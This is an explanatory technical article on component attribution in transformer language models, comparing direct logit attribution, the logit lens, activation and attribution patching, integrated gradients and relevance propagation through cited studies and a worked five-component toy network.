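# Tracing a neural network's output to the parts that produced it

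## What it means for a part of a network to drive an output

Component attribution is the study of which parts of a neural network produced a given output. A neural network is a mathematical function built from a very large number of small computations, mostly multiplications and additions. These computations use numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", all of the computations run. An engineer who wants to correct the model when it produces "Paris" would like to know which of them mattered. Most work on component attribution belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. People use the results to edit models, shrink them or check what they rely on.

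### The network as a graph

Researchers usually picture a network as a graph in which each node is a component, which can be a layer, a single neuron, or any other unit the researcher chooses to score. An arrow runs from one node to another if the second takes the first's output as an input. The arrows never form a loop, so a computer can work through the graph once from input to output, which is called the forward pass. A component's activation on an input is the number or vector it computes during that pass.

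*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that such a graph is a complete causal model, meaning that it fully accounts for how any valid input becomes an output. Unlike a medical researcher studying a disease, anyone who has a network's weights can list every cause of an output, reset one of them, and run the network again, though it is still hard to decide what to count as a cause.

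The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, has a graph that is convenient for tracing because the outputs of its layers are added together. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each later layer adds its output to this vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward block, which contains the neurons, works on one position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input and add their results back into it. Most software computes a layer's heads together, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is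 equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results, which is why it makes sense to score a single head.

After the last layer the network multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, and obtains one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out in a form that comes to this:

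logit of "Rome" = share of the starting vector + shares of all attention heads + shares of all feed-forward blocks

A component's direct contribution to the logit for "Rome" is the dot product of the vector the component added and the unembedding column for "Rome". This calculation is called direct logit attribution.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) justifies the calculation by saying that the logit is linear in the summed layer outputs, but its formula for the output includes a normalisation step between the sum and the unembedding. That step divides the whole vector by a measure of its spread, so each component's share depends a little on all the others. Ferrando and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to treat the divisor as a constant, fixed at its value in the run, so that the shares add up again.

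A more serious limit is that the direct contribution leaves out a component's effect on later components, which take the sum as their input. A head in layer 3 may add nothing that directly favours "Rome" and still determine the answer, because a feed-forward block in layer 20 responds to what the head added. In a transformer with one layer, a head's output appears twice in the formula for the logits, once on its own and once in the feed-forward block's input. The head's total effect includes both appearances, but its direct contribution includes only the first.

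The gradient of the output with respect to a component's activation a is the rate at which the output changes as a moves a very small distance from its present value. If the gradient is 3, raising a by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The backward pass, a second sweep through the graph, computes this rate for every component at once by applying the chain rule from the output towards the input. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the present value. If a dimmer switch is turned well past the point where the lamp reaches full brightness, the gradient of brightness is zero because a slight turn either way changes nothing, but turning the switch all the way down would leave the room dark.

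### Four choices behind the question

Saying which part of the model drove the output "Rome" requires first choosing an output quantity, a set of components, a baseline and a definition of "drove".

To measure what drives the output "Rome", we need to represent that output as a number. Using its probability can make the same contribution look trivial or decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the logits would be without it. A single logit avoids this problem but has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A component that favours city names in general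 raises both logits, so its effect cancels out. The logit difference can still mislead when the network starts with a high logit for "Paris", because a change that merely damages the network lowers that logit and raises the difference as if something had helped "Rome".

The quantity to explain can also lie inside the network, and this choice can greatly change the resulting explanation. Mueller reexamined a published analysis of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. A feature here is a direction in the network's activations, identified by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder, that often has a nameable meaning. The published graph included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it showed nothing leading into that feature. When Mueller took the feature's own activation as the quantity to explain, he found a chain leading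 into it, from detectors of particular numbers in the earliest layer to detectors of number sequences and then detectors of increasing sequences. These detectors were missing from the published graph because it selected features by their effect on the final answer.

Investigators can divide a network into components more or less as they like. A coarse division always yields an answer, but the answer can be uninformative. For example, the residual stream at the last token after the final layer drives every output, because everything passes through it. Finer units are easier to interpret, but they are more numerous and more likely to duplicate one another. Their scores need not add up to the score of the block that contains them, since a network may need at least one of two neurons without needing both. Token position also matters, because the same head does different work at "Colosseum" and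 at "in". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units and subdividing the ones that turn out to matter. This saves effort, but it misses any part whose effect disappears in the coarse score.

A component's contribution must also be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects which components get credit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with its Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro", locates the components that handle the language of the text, while comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that handle the landmark. Components that treat both prompts alike, such as those that register a request for a place, score zero under the second comparison, even if the model would do badly without them. Some researchers use a fixed value instead of a second prompt. An activation of zero is one option,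 but it has no special meaning for most components. The average activation can also be a poor baseline. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a combination the network never produces. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced a method of scoring by difference from a reference, listed how to choose a good reference among its open questions.

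What remains is the verb. "Drove" has at least four senses in this literature:

| Sense | What it claims about a component |
|---|---|
| Wrote to the output directly | Its own addition to the output score was large |
| Was necessary | With this component at its baseline value and the other inputs to the run unchanged, the output would have been different |
| Was sufficient | With the run at its baseline and only this component set to its actual value, the output would have returned |
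| Would change the output if altered | A small change to its present activation would move the output |

People too easily confuse how much a feature contributes to an output with how sensitive the output is to that feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the first "global" attribution, which measures a feature's effect relative to a baseline, and the second "local" attribution, which measures the response to an infinitesimally small change. For example, if the output is 10a + b, with a = 0, b = 5 and a baseline of 0 for both, the output of 5 comes entirely from b. But the output is ten times as sensitive to a, so raising it takes a smaller change to a than to b.

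A part can also be necessary for an output without being sufficient, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that switches on only if two others are both on. Each of the two is then necessary, but neither is sufficient. If the component instead switches on when either is on, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so a test for necessity misses both. That test applies the counterfactual account of causation, in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller traces this account to David Hume and David Lewis.

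A second problem with that account is that dependence may not carry through a chain of causes, which matters when tracing an output backwards link by link. If a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked, the boulder did not save their life. Mueller thinks such breaks are normal in networks because so many routes run between any two components. So a strong link from one head to a second, and another from the second to the output, do not establish that the output depended on the first head.

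### Components, inputs and training data

An investigator can trace the same output to things other than components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three targets. Feature attribution scores the parts of the input, such as the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image ("feature" here means an input feature, not a sparse autoencoder feature). Data attribution scores the training examples, based on how the output would differ if the network had learned from other data. Component attribution scores the network's internal parts. These methods can reveal different things about the same output. For example, the input scores may not show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute of a person, while the component scores identify neurons that encode a biased pattern.

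The three fields developed separately, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they use the same few techniques: changing something and observing the effect, taking a gradient, or fitting a linear approximation. The argument about techniques is convincing, since several methods for scoring components began as methods for scoring pixels. Zhang and colleagues also report the opposing view that the fields will do better apart, because each has its own aims and its own competing methods (for component attribution, these are methods that prune a network). Even if the fields are unified, components still differ from pixels. Pixels are not computed from one another, but some components feed others, so the credit a component receives may belong partly to the component that fed it.

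### A network of five components

A toy network is useful for comparing methods on equal terms because anyone can check the arithmetic. The one used here has one input, x, and five components. Components A and B feed C, which outputs their sum, capped at 1. Component D feeds E. The actual input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0.

| Quantity | Rule | Value on the baseline (x = 0) | Value on the actual input (x = 1) |
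|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2x | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2x | 0 | 2 |
| C | min(1, A + B) | 0 | 1 |
| D | x | 0 | 1 |
| E | D | 0 | 1 |
| Output y | 3C + E | 0 | 4 |

A and B pose a problem because either alone is enough to bring C to its ceiling of 1. If A had stayed at its baseline value, B would still have brought C to 1, and the same is true with A and B swapped. Neither made a difference individually, but if both had stayed at baseline, C would have been 0. Mueller illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle breaks. It is absurd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle, but saying that each did counts the same breakage twice.

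This is called overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) uses the term whenever a theory of causality recognises a cause that fails the but-for test, the test of whether the effect would have occurred without that cause. In preemption, a related case, one rock arrives first, and the second would have had the same effect if the first had missed. Researchers have found preemption in language models, where some attention heads take over when another fails. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had yet shown overdetermination in a large language model. If several components push towards the same result, their effects mostly add up, so each one's effect can still be detected. A and B are therefore a deliberately hard case, which is useful because a method that fails on them gives no warning that it has failed.

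The other branch has no redundancy, but methods can still disagree about D. D affects y only through E, so a method that counts direct contributions will assign it zero, while a method that counts total effects will not.

All of this describes post-hoc tracing, which means working out after the fact which components drove an output in a network that wasn't designed to show them. The alternative is built-in traceability, where the network's own operation records or exposes the components that produced an output. A mixture of experts is a partial example. For each input, a router selects or weights a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and an operator can log the router's choices as they happen. Post-hoc tracing works on networks that already exist, but it has to infer the answer. Built-in traceability records part of the answer directly, though someone has to build the network that way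 and accept any drawbacks of the design. The record also doesn't settle every sense of "drove". For example, a log entry for expert 7 shows that expert 7 ran, but not whether the output would have been different without it.

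## Recorded activations: what the run itself shows

The quickest way to gather evidence about an output is to record the run that produced it. The investigator attaches small pieces of code called hooks to the network's layers, runs the input once and saves the activations as the network computes them, without changing the computation. On a model with 8 billion parameters, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) took about 10 seconds to score 64 components from recordings of a pair of responses, compared with about 30 minutes to alter the same components one at a time.

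### Splitting the score into contributions

An investigator can compute direct contributions from a recording alone. The logit for "Rome" splits into one share per component if the final normalisation is held fixed. That step multiplies each coordinate of the final vector by a learned gain and divides it by a number ρ, which measures the vector's spread. With ρ fixed at its recorded value, the normalisation and the unembedding combine into a single direction d. Each coordinate of d is the gain times the matching entry in the unembedding column for "Rome", divided by ρ. A component that added the vector c has a direct contribution of c · d. To explain the logit difference, the investigator builds d from the column for "Rome" minus the column for "Paris". *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) instead subtracts the average of all the columns, so that raising every logit equally doesn't count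 as a contribution.

The same formula works for a single neuron, which adds its activation a times a fixed vector w. Its direct contribution is a × (w · d), so even a highly active neuron contributes nothing directly if w is at a right angle to d.

The output of the five-component network is 3C + E. Direct contribution therefore gives C a score of 3 and E a score of 1, which add up to the output of 4. A, B and D score 0 because they don't appear in that formula.

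Fixing ρ makes the contributions add up, but they then don't predict exactly what would happen if a component were missing. Removing components shrinks the final vector, so the network divides by a smaller ρ and inflates all the logits together. Oskin found that on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, this inflation was large enough to give the measured effect of removals the wrong sign. Measuring the predicted token's lead over its strongest competitor avoids most of this problem.

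Contributions for and against the predicted token cancel, which makes it harder to say how many components were responsible. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and scored 46,080 components, each a neuron or one channel of an attention head. Contributions against the predicted token typically added up to about twenty times the net total. Counting from the largest contribution down, it took 53 components to reach 90% of the net total and 23,971 to reach 90% of the total with signs ignored. Both counts used the same predictions and scores and differed only in the denominator.

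Oskin prefers the smaller number, arguing that the opposing contributions are a by-product of the network moving information between layers and keeping it organised. This has some support, since removing the 128 highest-scoring components changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5%. But if the negative contributions are twenty times the net, the positive ones are about twenty-one times the net, and the 53 components supply only around 4% of the positive total. The remaining positive contributions cancel against the negative ones, but this does not establish that each of them was irrelevant.

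### Reading the layers in order

An investigator can also add up direct contributions one layer at a time. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced a way to do this, the logit lens, in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. The investigator takes the running vector after some layer and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to it, as if it were the final vector. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The method can work because every layer adds to the same vector that the unembedding eventually receives, as Elhage and colleagues explained a year later in their account of the residual stream.

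If we ignore changes in ρ, the lens reading for "Rome" after layer 10 is the starting vector's share plus all the direct contributions up to that layer. The readings therefore contain the same information as the direct contributions, but as a running total across layers. In the five-component network, the reading would be 0 after A, B and D, 3 after C, and 4 after E.

In Oskin's 12-layer model, the predicted token first appears in the running vector at layer 8. Its reading is below zero until then. The input token at that position starts with a reading of +0.45, which disappears within one layer, so neither token is readable for most of the network's depth.

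Nadaf applied the idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses to guide the training of other models. A reward model outputs a single number instead of a list of logits, so d is the vector of weights that produces that number. Nadaf recorded activations from two reward models, using about 695 pairs of responses in each, one preferred and one rejected, and noted how deep in the network the gap between the two readings first reached half its final size. In Skywork, this happened about 90% of the way through for every kind of preference. In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 64% to 78%, and individual pairs varied widely.

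Nadaf attributes the spread to ArmoRM's design, which weighs 19 separate objectives differently for each prompt. That may be right, but by default the library averages ArmoRM's 19 directions into one. If the readings used that default, they track a slightly different score from the one the model outputs, which could explain some of the irregularity.

The logit lens may first show an answer in a late layer even though the network computed it earlier. The lens decodes every layer in the terms of the last one, and a middle layer may represent the answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Oskin tested this on connections between components. When the unembedding decoded what one component passed to another, the scores had a correlation of −0.02 with the actual connections, which made the components look unconnected. Decoding the same connections in the receiving layer's terms raised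 the correlation to +0.28.

Oskin obtained those terms by placing each token in many contexts, recording the input to a given layer's feed-forward block, and averaging the recordings for each token. The averages form a dictionary of how each token is represented at that layer. An older remedy, the tuned lens of 2023, trains a separate translation for each layer. It can also recover information that the plain lens misses, but Oskin objects that its users then have a second trained model to understand.

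When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each new token adds a reading at every layer, so an investigator can check at which token, as well as at which layer, the eventual answer becomes readable. Differences between tokens are harder to interpret than differences between layers at a single token. Later tokens can use earlier activations through attention, but they also depend on the words the model has already written, so the answer may reach them through the text. Nadaf's library can score a chain of reasoning step by step, but it cannot yet attribute a step's score to components.

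Oskin tested whether the work done at one token serves the tokens after it. The experiment kept only the components credited with the current prediction and removed all the others at that position. It then compared the damage with that from keeping an equally small random set. The damage was almost identical over the next 16 to 512 tokens, and Oskin concludes that the removed components were not mainly storing information for later. The comparison alone cannot support this, because both versions removed nearly all of the 46,080 components and would have destroyed any stored information equally. Better evidence is that the prediction error (cross-entropy) on the next 16 tokens rose only slightly in both cases, by less than 0.1.

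### Following the credit backwards

Measuring direct contribution assigns no credit to a component that affects the output only through other components. UNPACK, a method from *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), is meant to fix this without running the network again. It starts from the direct contributions and passes each component's credit back to the earlier components that supplied its input.

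An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at each position up to that point. The better the match, the more of that position's value vector the head brings in. UNPACK first divides the head's credit among the positions it drew from, then divides each position's share among the earlier components according to how much each one added to the match. A fuller version also credits the components that supplied the query and the value. For a feed-forward block, UNPACK divides the credit among neurons and then among the components that drove each neuron. It repeats this process, dropping negligible shares, until the remaining credit has reached the input tokens. It produces a list of routes, each with a score.

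Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on a task whose workings were already known. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the small GPT-2 model should continue with "Alice". Wang and colleagues had used interventions to identify 26 heads that perform this task, including some that detect the repeated name, some that suppress it, and some that copy the other name to the output. UNPACK recovered the three kinds of connection that Chen and colleagues looked for. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of third or better.

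It also gave different credit to two occurrences of the same word. When Chen and colleagues traced the score for "Bob" in such sentences, the first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the second mention's place received 23.9% of the credit for its own score. The second mention's low share fits the known mechanism, in which that mention triggers the suppression of "Bob". The first mention also received more credit than the second in five Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

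These results depend heavily on the version of the method used. Of the six that Chen and colleagues tried, the three that followed only the keys ranked "Alice" as the most important token in 1% to 21% of prompts, and the three that followed queries, keys and values did so in 51% to 97%. Chen and colleagues could tell which version worked on this task because they already knew the answer, which an investigator tracing an unexplained output would not. The rankings of heads also leave out feed-forward blocks and first-layer heads, because these lie on so many routes that they accumulate large totals whether or not they matter.

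Oskin's model provides evidence that tracing credit back to earlier components can find ones that matter. Removing the earlier components credited with driving a given component cut its activation by two thirds, while removing the same number of random ones left it unchanged. Direct contribution misses this effect because it counts only what each component adds to the output itself.

Dividing credit backwards also changes the scores in the five-component network. A and B supply equal parts of C's input, so each receives 1.5 of C's 3, and D receives E's 1. This improves D's score, since E's value comes entirely from D. The split between A and B is a convention. It follows from the sizes of their inputs to C and would be the same if C had no ceiling, even though removing either one would then lower the output.

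### Comparing two versions of a model

A recording can also be compared with one from another version of the same network. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, asked whether that subject could be identified from the activations, even on unrelated text.

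Researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They decoded the resulting vectors into tokens with the logit lens and Patchscope, a related technique that inserts a vector into a short prompt and records what the model predicts next. They also added the vectors to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its difference vectors decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the vectors added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a text about cats and coffee.

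To avoid relying on their own reading of such lists, Minder and colleagues gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the guesses. The agent, which could also send the models five prompts, identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent with fifty prompts but no activation differences did so for 39%. On specific details, the first agent earned a high grade for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

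The difference vectors affected the models' outputs. In three models that had learned false facts, Minder and colleagues reset the activations to their original values along the difference vector only. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, which suggests they had been using that direction. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary text. Minder and colleagues regard the trace as overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about baking can reduce its error by representing baking all the time.

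The explanation suggests that this method may work poorly for auditing ordinary models. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably name the purpose of the fine-tuning, although one of the models also learned less of the intended material. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. The method also finds only a direction in the middle layer. It does not identify the heads or neurons that produce that direction, or show whether a particular output depended on it. OpenAI's comparison of activation differences with attribution, described among the company case reports, is relevant to that last limitation.

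### Checking the scores against interventions

Nadaf's reward models allow a direct comparison between recorded contributions and activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. The 64 components were the attention and feed-forward blocks of 32 layers, numbered from 0. On one pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, Skywork's largest direct contributions came from the last three feed-forward blocks, with 5.60 for layer 31, 1.90 for layer 30 and 0.91 for layer 29. Patching had its largest effects in the first two layers, with 30.31 for the feed-forward block of layer 0, 11.53 for that of layer 1 and 6.09 for attention in layer 0. Patching the late blocks had effects close to zero.

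Nadaf repeated this for two other kinds of preference and for ArmoRM, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means both methods put the 64 components in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Kind of preference | Rank correlation in Skywork | Rank correlation in ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
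| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |

The correlations average −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Three of the six are significant at the 5% level, and all three are negative (Nadaf's caption counts only two). But each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the p-values don't show whether other pairs would give similar results. The table is good evidence that direct contribution can fail to predict the effect of patching, but only weak evidence that the two are usually opposed.

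Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that other paths can compensate for the loss of a late block but not an early one. This cannot be right for the last feed-forward block, because no component comes after it to compensate. Apart from the normalisation, replacing its output should change the reward by the difference between what the block adds for the two responses. An effect near zero suggests that it adds about the same amount for both. Its contribution would then be large compared with zero but very small compared with the other response, and the choice of baseline would explain much of the disagreement at the top of the network.

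The patching scores may exaggerate how much an early block had to do with the preference. Across Skywork's helpfulness pairs, the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses differed by 6.4 on average. Patching a single early block changed the reward by 30.31, several times as much as swapping the whole response normally would. The patch may have disrupted the network by combining the early activations of one response with the text of another.

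Oskin found a milder version of the same bias in next-token prediction. Components in the later half of the 12-layer model had about twice the direct contribution of those in the earlier half, but removing the 16 highest-scoring components changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half. Oskin expresses the mismatch as a factor of 0.53, apparently the ratio of the effects divided by the ratio of the credit, so 1 would mean no bias. With 64 components, the factor was 0.65. Late layers get too much credit because their output is in a form that the unembedding picks up directly. The bias did not appear in every model Oskin tested.

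A component's direct contribution still partly predicts the effect of removing it. Removing components that Oskin credited with less than 5% of the push towards a token lowered the token's score by about a third of a logit, while removing those credited with more than 15% lowered it by over two logits. Removing several components together lowered the score by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components partly made up for the loss.

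An even simpler score ignores the output and ranks components by the size of their activations. It did surprisingly well in a test by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured how quickly the correct token's probability fell as they removed components from the top of the list, and how quickly it recovered as they restored them in the same order. Ranking heads by activation size scored 92.77 on factual statements and 92.92 on the Alice-and-Bob task, while attribution patching, a much more sophisticated method that uses gradients, scored 81.39 and 84.39.

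Jantsch and colleagues do not explain this, but the likely reason is that the ranking of heads puts all of them ahead of the neurons. The model has 1,024 heads in total and about 14,000 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so this order would restore the entire attention mechanism with about 0.2% of the components. The ranking of neurons by activation size fits this explanation, because it leaves attention until last and its recovery score on the factual statements is 27.58, almost the same as the 27.55 of a random order. A fairer test of activation size would compare it with a random order of the heads, also placed ahead of the neurons.

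Oskin's results also suggest that activation size is a poor guide to which components produced an output. Removing the 64 most active components lowered the predicted token's logit by 2.7 times the average change in the other logits. For the 64 components with the largest direct contributions, the ratio was 5.5. Highly active components tend to affect all the logits, so removing them damages the prediction even if they have little to do with that prediction in particular.

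A score computed from a single recording cannot establish whether an active component mattered. In the five-component network, the recording shows A and B both at 2 and C at its ceiling of 1, but not what C would have been with A at 0. Someone who knows the rule for C can work out that C would still be 1, but that means recomputing C with a different input, which is already an intervention.

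## Gradients with respect to activations

To find out what C would have been without A, an investigator has to run part of the network again. Doing this for every component of a large model is slow. Llama-3.1-8B has about 450,000 neurons for each token of the prompt, and each would need its own run. With gradients, the investigator can estimate the effect of removing each neuron, using two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them together.

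### Estimating the effect of a patch

Let a₁ be a component's activation on the actual prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a₀ its activation on the baseline prompt, "The Louvre is in". Activation patching repeats the run on the actual prompt with a₀ in place of a₁ and measures the change in an output score m. Here m is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If m falls from 5 to 2, the component's effect on m is 3.

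Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the repeated run with a straight-line estimate. Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the component's activation in the actual run. The patch changes the activation by δ = a₀ − a₁, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

m(a₁ + δ) − m(a₁) ≈ g · δ

The component's score is the output lost, so the sign flips, giving g · (a₁ − a₀). For an attention head, whose activation is a vector, "·" denotes a dot product.

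One backward pass gives g for every component, because the gradient for an early component is computed from the gradients of the later ones it feeds. In the five-component network, each unit of C adds 3 to y. C is already at its ceiling, so each unit of A adds 0 to C and therefore 3 × 0 = 0 to y.

The gradient alone shows which activations could change the output, including those that did not. For example, a neuron that responds to landmarks might have a gradient of 5 and an activation of 0.7 on both prompts. Increasing its activation would favour "Rome", but multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation gives a score of zero because the activation is the same on both prompts.

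Jantsch and colleagues measured how much multiplying the gradient by the token's embedding matters when scoring the words of a prompt, using the same kind of removal and recovery test as for components. On reading-comprehension questions, the combined score was 1.75 for a random order, −3.27 for the gradient alone, and 29.15 for the gradient times the embedding.

In the five-component network, gradient times difference gives A and B scores of 0, C a score of 3, and D and E scores of 1. D's score now includes its effect through E, which direct contribution left out. A's score is correct for a patch to A alone, since B keeps C at its ceiling. But patching A and B together would lower y by 3, while their scores add up to 0.

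Taking the gradient in the other run produces a different error. At x = 0, C is below its ceiling and the gradient for A is 3, so the estimated effect of raising A from 0 to 2 is 6. The true effect is 3, because C cannot rise above 1.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

C has saturated, meaning that its output no longer responds to small changes in its input. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score a network's inputs, deals with this by averaging the gradient over the whole route from the baseline to the actual value:

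score of v = (v₁ − v₀) × ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂v) dα

Here v₀ is the baseline value and v₁ is the actual value, and the gradient for each α is evaluated at v₀ + α(v₁ − v₀). In practice, a program averages the gradients at n evenly spaced points, which takes n backward passes.

Suppose A, B and D move from baseline together. A + B is then 4α, so C reaches its ceiling a quarter of the way along. The gradient for A is 3 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.75. Multiplying that by A's difference of 2 gives 1.5. B also gets 1.5, and D, whose gradient is 1 throughout, gets 1.

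These scores sum to 4, exactly the difference between the output on the actual input and on the baseline. This property is called completeness. At every step along the route, the change in the output equals the sum of each component's gradient times its movement, so adding up the steps gives the whole change. Completeness holds for a set of components that every path from input to output crosses exactly once, such as A, B and D. Adding C would count the same 3 twice.

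The scores of 1.5 also depend on moving A and B together. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) move one attention head at a time and leave the rest at their actual values. If A moves alone, B keeps C at its ceiling throughout, so A scores 0. The score must be 0 because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the difference between its two ends, which is the effect of patching A. Integrating one component at a time therefore corrects the straight-line error for that component but still does not detect redundancy.

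Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so many ways of dividing 4 among A, B and D would satisfy it. An impossibility theorem, discussed later with the other proofs, also limits what complete attributions can establish.

### Attention, normalisation and relevance propagation

An attention head uses softmax to turn its match scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose it gives "Colosseum" a weight of 0.99 and the only other position 0.01. The gradient of the first weight with respect to its own match score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If a patch lowers that match score by 6, the straight-line estimate is a drop of 0.06 in the weight, but the weight actually drops by 0.79, to about 0.20.

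Normalisation causes a different problem. Doubling the running vector also doubles the divisor and leaves the logits unchanged, so the gradient along the vector is zero. With a baseline of zero, gradient times activation therefore gives the final vector a score of 0, even though the logits are computed entirely from that vector.

Relevance propagation avoids both problems by changing the backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value in the run, while the forward pass stays as it was. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a version called RelP with these rules:

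| Step in the network | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the divisor fixed |
| Activation function x · σ(x) | Hold the factor σ(x) fixed |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed |
| Product of two activations | Halve the gradient passed to each |

The last rule prevents double counting. If a neuron's activation is a product p × q, gradient times value assigns the full product to each of p and q. Halving each share makes the two add up to the product, which preserves completeness.

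For C, the same approach treats the ceiling as multiplication by ¼, since an input of 4 produced an output of 1. The gradient for A is then 3 × ¼ = 0.75, and A's score is 1.5. Integrated gradients gives the same score, but this method needs only a single backward pass. The two methods can disagree in deeper networks.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP and integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether the model follows "The parents" with "are" or "is". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences. Then, on 40 other pairs, they left the top-scoring neurons unchanged and set the rest to their average activations. With RelP, about 200 neurons preserved almost the entire logit difference between the two verb forms. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes.

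When the attention weights are held fixed, components that determined where a head attended get no credit for it. Jantsch and colleagues give them credit by dividing it among the head's query, key and value. Their treatment of softmax gives up completeness for a more stable gradient. In their test on the words of a prompt, this method scored 74.78 on reading comprehension and 28.09 on factual statements, versus 61.61 and 14.57 for integrated gradients. But simply averaging the attention weights scored 72.40 on reading comprehension, so a high score on that task may mostly reflect finding where the model attended.

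### Curvature and cancelling effects

A component may raise the output along one path and lower it along another. If the effects are +5.0 and −4.9, the total is +0.1. Underestimating the first effect by 10% gives an estimated total of −0.4, which has the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang published a way of detecting and reducing such errors in June 2026. They keep the next term of the Taylor expansion:

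m(a₁ + δ) − m(a₁) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The full matrix would be enormous, but the program only has to compute the product Hδ, which it does by differentiating g · δ in another backward pass. If the patch is large, the program can split it into K smaller steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K².

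Correcting a neuron's score for curvature requires the curvature of the whole network. Using the curvature of the neuron's own activation function instead produced errors above 750%, and that curvature had a correlation of only 0.04 with the network's.

Zhang and Wang also use the second term to flag estimates that may be unreliable. Their reliability score is the size of ½ δᵀHδ divided by the size of g · δ. When opposing paths cancel, g · δ is small and the score tends to be high. On Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off.

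The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to continue with "Alice".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
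| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |

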